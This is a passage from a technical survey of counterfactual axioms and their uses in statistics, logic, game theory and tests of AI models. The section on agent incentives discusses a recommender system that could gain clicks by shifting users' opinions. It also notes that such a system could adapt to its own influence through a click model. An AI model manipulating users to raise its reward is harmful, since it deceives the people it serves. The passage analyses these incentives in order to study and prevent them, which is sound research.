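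A standard method gives the wrong answer when there are such patients. Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that a drug's average effect among patients who comply with their assignment can be estimated as the effect of assignment on recovery divided by its effect on taking the drug. The usual assumptions are that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and that assignment affects recovery only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of tables in which both assumptions hold and the ratio is always 1/2, but the true effect is 1/2 + ε, where ε is the share of such patients. The method also requires Y_x to equal Y_xz, which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin introduced as notation. This equality follows from the assumption about assignment if composition holds, so users of the method have relied on composition without stating it.

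#### How merging values breaks the axioms

Composition and reversibility can fail when the variables are too coarse. In Ibeling and Icard's example, X has the values 0, 1 and 2, which we can read as the number of tablets a patient takes, and Y is 1 if the patient feels well. For one patient the table contains these facts:

- X = 1 and Y = 1: the patient took one tablet and feels well.
- Y_{X=2} = 0: with two tablets, the patient would feel ill.
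- X_{Y=0} = 1: if someone had made the patient feel ill, the patient would still have taken one tablet.

A structural model can represent this table by setting X to 1, and Y to 0 if X is 2 and to 1 otherwise. If we merge the values 1 and 2 of X into "took the drug", composition fails, because the patient took the drug and feels well but would have felt ill after taking the drug. Reversibility also fails. The patient would be ill if made to take the drug, and would have taken the drug if made ill, so the axiom implies that the patient is ill, when in fact the patient feels well.

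The merging works only because the table omits the outcome for one tablet, Y_{X=1} = 1. If we include it, "would have felt ill after taking the drug" becomes both true and false, so the coarse table has no consistent entry. Statisticians rule this out by assuming that no treatment comes in different versions with different outcomes, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption.

Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin causal model, even one that violates the axioms, can be obtained by merging variables in some representable model. Their construction gives each variable a separate copy for every intervention in the table. Because this works for any table, the theorem shows that coarse variables could explain a failure of composition, but not whether they do in a given case.

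#### Which structural model

A table can be representable and still disagree with the structural model that actually generated the data. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives an example about hiring. T is an applicant's gender (0 for women, 1 for men), X is work experience and Y is the score of the application:

X = αT + U_X, Y = X + βT + U_Y.

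Setting T from 0 to 1 in these equations changes experience by α and the score by α + β. An analyst using potential outcomes would typically assume that, among people with equal experience, gender is independent of the potential scores. Comparing men and women within such a group then gives an effect of β. If β = −α and α is not zero, for instance, setting T in the equations leaves the score unchanged, but the analyst still finds an effect of gender.

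Both sets of counterfactuals satisfy consistency, so we cannot use the axioms to choose between them. In the equations, experience can change with gender, while the analyst assumes it stays fixed. De Lara concludes that defining potential outcomes through interventions on the true model is a choice that researchers should state openly.

#### Probabilities and graphs

Statistical questions are mostly about probabilities, such as the probability that a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment. Ibeling and Icard extend Halpern's theorem to a language of inequalities between such probabilities and their sums and products. A complete system for unique-solution models consists of the laws of probability and the statement that each instance of effectiveness, composition and reversibility has probability 1.

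Researchers often know more than this, because they have a causal graph. Its arrows show which variables appear in each equation, and its two-headed arcs mark pairs of variables with correlated exogenous causes. For a given acyclic graph, Ibeling and Icard add two principles:

- Once we have set all the variables with arrows into Y, setting further variables does not change Y.
- If no arc joins any variable in one group to any variable in another, and the groups do not overlap, then the two groups respond independently to their direct causes.

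They prove the resulting system complete when the variables fall into separate clusters, with an arc between every two variables in the same cluster and none between clusters. The proof does not cover a graph with arcs from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C. Whether such graphs need further axioms was an open question in 2023.

### Counterfactuals without equations or interventions

If closeness orders and tables can both supply counterfactuals, then theories that use counterfactuals may not need structural models. Halpern and Pass (2025) show this for the Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause in *Causality Without Causal Models*. In their version, A caused B if both occurred and there is some true fact C such that B would not have occurred if A had not occurred but C had still held. A must also have no unnecessary parts. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle,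 and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that fact, C, had still held without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause.

This definition works in any model that assigns truth values to counterfactuals. In closeness structures that match an acyclic causal model, it agrees with the original definition, provided C comes from a suitable set of facts.

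It also allows backtracking, or reasoning from a change to different earlier causes. An intervention on the sprinkler never changes the weather, but in ordinary speech we might say that if the sprinkler had been running, the day would have been dry. Likewise, the closest world where Billy does not throw may be one where neither child felt like throwing. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. Including the context in C blocks this inference.

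Antecedents with "or" and "not" remain difficult. Halpern and Pass extend interventions to them with a rule that they admit looks ad hoc, under which a counterfactual is true if at least one way of making the antecedent true leads to the consequent. Suppose X and Y can each be 0, 1 or 2, Y is set equal to X, and X is actually 0. The rule makes both "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" true, because we could set X to 1 or to 2, whereas no closeness structure can make both true.

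*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) argues that counterfactuals do not need interventions either. Its basic object is a probability distribution over pairs of outcomes, one in the actual world and one in a counterfactual world. The two worlds can be independent, perfectly synchronised or anything in between. For questions that involve interventions, a second component describes how intervening in either world changes this distribution.

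In one example, a student skips a revision class and fails the exam. The probability of passing is 0.2 in a counterfactual world where we observe the student attending, and about 0.24 in one where an intervention makes the student attend.

Structural models and potential outcomes are special cases of this framework, which keeps effectiveness as an axiom but not consistency. In Park and colleagues' example, a student who attended the class and passed would pass with a probability of only about 0.91 if forced to attend. A structural model would make passing certain because it uses the same context in both worlds, whereas Park and colleagues let some of the chance factors differ, as when Barbero's coin is tossed again.

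### Provability

Some counterfactuals concern matters that logic already settles, such as what would follow if a program that in fact returns 0 returned 1. There is no agreed theory of these logical counterfactuals. At a 2015 workshop on decision theory, a participant proposed using the Galles–Pearl axioms as a sanity check for candidate theories, then applied them to a simple one. In that theory, for sentences of arithmetic x and y, "if x were true, y would be true" means that "x implies y" is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

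Effectiveness holds because "x implies x" is provable. Composition holds because, if x provably implies w, then x is provably equivalent to "x and w", so the two have the same provable consequences.

Reversibility has two premises here: that "x and w" provably implies y, and that "x and y" provably implies w. Both premises can hold even if x can be true while y and w are both false. Given the premises, x provably implies y exactly when x provably implies "y or w". This is because, when x is true, y follows from "y or w": if w is true, the first premise implies y.

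The original derivation wrongly presented this condition as both necessary and sufficient for the axiom. It is not necessary, because the axiom also holds vacuously whenever one of its premises fails. The error comes from using a rule of provability logic in both directions. If "A implies B" is provable, then B is provable whenever A is, but the converse does not follow.

Reversibility fails, for example, when x is any provable sentence, y is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and w is the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, which in effect states that it is not itself provable. Each of y and w provably implies the other, but neither is provable if Peano arithmetic is consistent. They are the logical counterpart of the copying pair, because it is provable that they have the same truth value, but not which one.

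However, checking the three axioms does not reveal a more serious defect in reading counterfactuals as provable implications. If x is provably false, it provably implies everything, so all three axioms hold, including reversibility, but "if x, then y" and "if x, then not y" are both true. This happens with the program that returns 0, since running it yields a proof that it does not return 1. This reading violates the equality axiom, C1 in Halpern's list, by which no variable has two values under the same intervention.

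## What the axioms do in analyses of incentives and agency, and in tests of AI models

A causal influence diagram is an acyclic graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are ordinary variables, decisions, and utilities, which the decision-maker tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker observes, and the other arrows show which variables appear in which equations. A decision has no equation until a policy supplies one. The equations then form an acyclic structural causal model, so the Galles–Pearl axioms hold.

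### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to work out which variables an AI system gains by influencing. In one of their examples, a system chooses posts D to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions X, and posts and opinions together determine the number of clicks U, which the system maximises. The designers want posts that suit the user, but they do not want the system to win clicks by shifting opinions. A shift in opinions could be a side effect, so the designers need to know how much of the posts' effect on clicks comes from the change in opinions.

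A nested counterfactual isolates that part. U_{X_d}(u) is the value of U when we set X to the value it would have had under decision d, and leave D as the policy chose it. In the example, it is the number of clicks on the posts actually shown, from a user with the opinions that posts d would have produced. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the decision-maker observes, if every optimal policy satisfies

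E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

The nested statement "U_{X_d}(u) = y" can be written in ordinary counterfactuals: for some value x of X, both X_d(u) = x and U_x(u) = y. By definiteness and equality, X_d(u) = x holds for exactly one x. The nested statement is therefore a disjunction of conjunctions, which Halpern's language can express.

The definition does not specify d, but by composition the choice matters. If the policy already chooses d in context u, setting D to d changes nothing, so X_d(u) = X(u). Setting X to that value changes nothing either, so U_{X_d}(u) = U(u). A decision d can therefore reveal an incentive only if it differs from the policy's choice. This makes "for some d" the natural reading, but it is still ambiguous when several policies are optimal. Suppose D is 0 or 1, X = D, and U is 1 if X equals D and 0 otherwise. Always choosing 0 is optimal, and so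 is always choosing 1. U changes only for d = 1 under the first policy and only for d = 0 under the second. So there is an incentive if d may vary with the policy, but not if the same d must work for every optimal policy.

#### The graphical criterion

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof that the path is necessary starts from the fact that, if it is missing, either no directed path runs from D to X or none runs from X to a utility node.

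- If no path runs from D to X, then X_d(u) = X(u) for every d. Call this value x. Since X already has the value x, composition gives U_x(u) = U(u), and U_x(u) is U_{X_d}(u).
- If no path runs from X to U, then U_x(u) = U(u) for every x, including the value X_d(u). So again U_{X_d}(u) = U(u).

Either way, the two expectations are equal under every policy, so there is no incentive. The smallest example has D in {0, 1}, X = D and U = X. The table compares it with two variants that each remove one link, and takes d = 0 as the alternative decision. In the last row, D acts on U directly.

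| Equations | Optimal D | U | X_0 | U_{X_0} | Incentive on X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = D, U = X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| X = 1, U = X | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| X = D, U = D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

In the last row, the optimal policy always makes X equal to 1, but only as a side effect. The first row is also the core of the proof that a path is sufficient. For a longer path, Everitt and colleagues let each variable copy the one before it and set all other variables to 0. A path does not guarantee an incentive in a particular model, and the criterion does not measure how strong an incentive is.

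This argument depends mainly on the graph. If no path runs from D to X, we can order the variables with X before D, and Galles and Pearl's ordering axiom, Ord, then implies that X_d(u) = X(u). Composition, effectiveness and reversibility do not imply this equality, since they also hold in the model X = D, where X changes with d. The second case uses Ord with U before X. Composition is needed only for the last step of the first case. That step might not hold if "opinions" lumped together states of mind that lead to different numbers of clicks, since composition can fail for coarse variables. Effectiveness matters only when X is the decision, because D_d(u) = d then turns the nested term into U_d(u). Reversibility adds nothing because the models are acyclic.

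For the graph step, Everitt and colleagues cite Galles and Pearl's 1997 paper, *Axioms of Causal Relevance*. They go from X_d(u) = X(u) to U_{X_d}(u) = U(u) without naming composition, and their references include neither the 1998 paper nor Halpern. They take their definitions of submodels and counterfactuals from Pearl's textbook, and composition follows from those definitions.

#### Response incentives

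The same paper defines a second incentive, the response incentive, without nested counterfactuals. A policy responds to X if D_x(u) ≠ D(u) for some x and u, which by composition requires x to differ from the value X already has. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects grades, and gender has no effect on grades. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor, but none on gender, which is an input. The incentive on race disappears if the predictor no longer receives information about schools.

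Under a standard definition, a decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute.

#### A case the diagram misses

To stop the recommender from shifting opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original opinions. No path then runs from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the incentive to influence them disappears. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this depends on where the click model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the click model and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to how its posts influence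 people, which the diagram does not show.

This objection does not refute the theorem, which concerns interventions on variables while the equations stay fixed, whereas here one equation depends on another. Everitt and colleagues foresaw part of the problem and require the click model to predict what the original user would do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when nothing influences the equations of the non-decision variables.

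### Agents and cyclic decision rules

Kenton and colleagues represent such dependencies by giving each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable of a decision is its decision rule. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these numbers swap. A mouse that knows about the change will go left instead, and that response marks it as an agent. If finding cheese no longer depended on where the mouse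 ended up, the mouse would also stop responding to changes in how slippery the ice was, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater cooled the room. A reinforcement learning system counts as an agent during training, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

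When two agents each adapt to the other, their decision rules depend on each other and the model becomes cyclic. Kenton and colleagues are inconsistent about how many solutions such a model can have. In their discussion, they cite Halpern's axiomatisation and allow zero, one or several solutions, corresponding to a game's equilibria. In their appendix, they assume exactly one solution under every intervention, which they need to define counterfactuals. Under that assumption all three axioms hold, but reversibility does not follow from an ordering of the variables, as it does in acyclic models.

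The assumption excludes some simple games. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. If they do not randomise, each driver's best rule is to copy the other's, and both "left, left" and "right, right" are equilibria. These rules have the same form as the copying pair X = Y, Y = X. Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent breaks ties by a fixed order of preference, but this does not select an equilibrium here because neither driver faces a tie.

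In other games, tie-breaking can remove the only equilibrium. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 1/2. Every rule is equally good for each player at this equilibrium, so tie-breaking preserves it only if both players rank even randomisation first.

#### Answers with one value per equilibrium

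*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement of a unique solution. It replaces the equation for a decision rule with a relation, which may allow several rules in response to the same circumstances. A game can then have many rational outcomes or none, so the answer to a question is a set of values, one for each rational outcome.

In their example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and may go to university, which costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. A job is worth 5. The firm's hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one or 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. There are three kinds of Nash equilibrium, meaning outcomes in which each side's rule is a best response to the other's:

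| Worker | Hiring system | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| never goes | hires non-graduates, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | hires graduates, and non-graduates with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| always goes | hires graduates, and non-graduates with probability at most 3/5 | 7/2 |

If we observe that the worker went to university, this rules out the first kind of equilibrium, and the expected payoff is 4 or 7/2. The effect of an intervention depends on whether the firm knows about it in advance. If someone forces the worker to go after both sides have fixed their rules, Hammond and colleagues give the expected payoff as −3/2 or 7/2. Every value in between is also possible, because in the first kind of equilibrium the system may hire graduates with any probability. If instead the firm knows that a lottery will send half of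 all workers to university, a degree carries no information, so the system hires everyone and the expected payoff is 17/4.

Composition holds here only in the "some solution" form that Halpern uses for arbitrary models. If we set the worker's rule to "always go", as in the third kind of equilibrium, every equilibrium of that kind remains possible, but new outcomes appear in which the system would hire all non-graduates. These were not equilibria before, because the worker would have responded by skipping university.

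In a game where each of two players has one decision rule, the "some solution" form of reversibility implies that if a is a best response to b and b is a best response to a, then the two can occur together without any intervention. Such a pair is, by definition, a Nash equilibrium. The original axiom leads to a contradiction for the two drivers, as it does for the copying pair.

To answer counterfactuals about agents who randomise, a modeller must also choose among equations that produce the same probabilities. Hammond and colleagues use a separate random draw for each decision rule and each set of observations. If an agent keeps its rule and observes the same things, it makes the same choice, as composition requires. If the rule changes at all, the choice depends on a new draw. Suppose a worker went to university under a rule that gave a 0.50 probability of going. Under a rule that gave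 a probability of 0.51, the worker would have gone with probability 0.51, although one might expect near certainty.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness in causal Bayesian networks, without mechanism variables. It criticises the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* for finding an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. Causal Bayesian networks specify probabilities under interventions but not what would have happened in a particular context, so the measure does not rely on the counterfactuals that the axioms govern.

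### Scoring image models

Some AI models edit images to answer counterfactual questions, such as how a handwritten red 3 would have looked in blue. The true counterfactual image can't be observed, so there is usually nothing to compare the output with. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns the axioms into scores that can be computed without the true image. The model receives an image, the current values of its causes (here digit and colour) and the values they should have instead, and returns a new image.

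- *Composition.* Ask the model to change nothing, repeat this a chosen number of times, and measure the distance between the original image and the result. The ideal distance is zero.
- *Reversibility.* Ask for a change and then for the change back, repeat the cycle, and measure the distance from the original. The ideal is again zero, provided the image and its causes determine all the hidden factors.
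- *Effectiveness.* Change one cause, let a classifier or another program read that cause from the new image, and compare the reading with the requested value.

The classifier can be wrong, especially when causes are correlated in the data. If most 3s are red, it may predict the colour from the digit's shape. Monteiro and colleagues suggest resampling the training data to make digit and colour independent, which is possible only if the data contain every combination of the two.

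A model that returns every input unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility and fails only on effectiveness, so the first two scores mean little on their own. Even perfect scores on all three would not show that a model is right. For example, a model could turn thick red digits into thin blue ones and thin red digits into thick blue ones, then reverse these changes when turning blue digits red. It would leave an image unchanged when no change was requested, restore the original after each cycle and always produce the requested colour, but it would wrongly change the stroke thickness.

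A correct model can also fail the reversibility score. If an image is a pattern multiplied by a brightness, setting the brightness to 0 makes the image black, and nobody can then recover the pattern from it. The equations in this example are acyclic and satisfy all three axioms. The score therefore tests whether changes can be undone, which the reversibility axiom does not require. Monteiro and colleagues restrict the score to cases where changes can be undone, but admit that it is usually hard to tell whether a real case qualifies.

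They also describe the three axioms as "the necessary and sufficient properties of counterfactuals in any causal model". This claim is stronger than Halpern's theorem, which covers only models with unique solutions and needs other axioms besides these three. Even a complete system guarantees only that some model in the class fits the counterfactuals, and that model may not be the one that produced the images.

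### Checking a benchmark generator

When the equations are known, the axioms can be used to test software. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates random causal models, together with data, questions and the true answers. Researchers use these to test machine-learning methods that estimate causal effects. The program draws an acyclic graph, gives each variable an equation and a source of noise, and computes the answers from the equations.

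To check the program, Panayiotou and colleagues generated models with discrete variables, varying the number of variables, the density of arrows, the number of values per variable and the complexity of the noise. They then tested composition, effectiveness and reversibility, counting only exact matches as successes. All three axioms held in every sampled model, but about 5% of the tests of the independences implied by the graph failed, as did about 5.5% of the tests of the rules for interventions. They attribute most of these failures to limited sample size. Sampling error cannot affect the axioms, which concern exact values in a single context.

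The axioms are theorems for acyclic models, so a failure would have revealed a programming error. For example, composition would have failed if the program had drawn new noise when it computed a counterfactual. A wrong equation would have passed the test if the program had used it consistently.

Panayiotou and colleagues can compare each estimate with the true answer, so they do not use the axioms to grade the machine-learning methods themselves. In one test on counterfactual questions about two-valued variables, the mean error was 0.20 for a diffusion-based method and 0.52 for one based on normalising flows, another kind of generative model.
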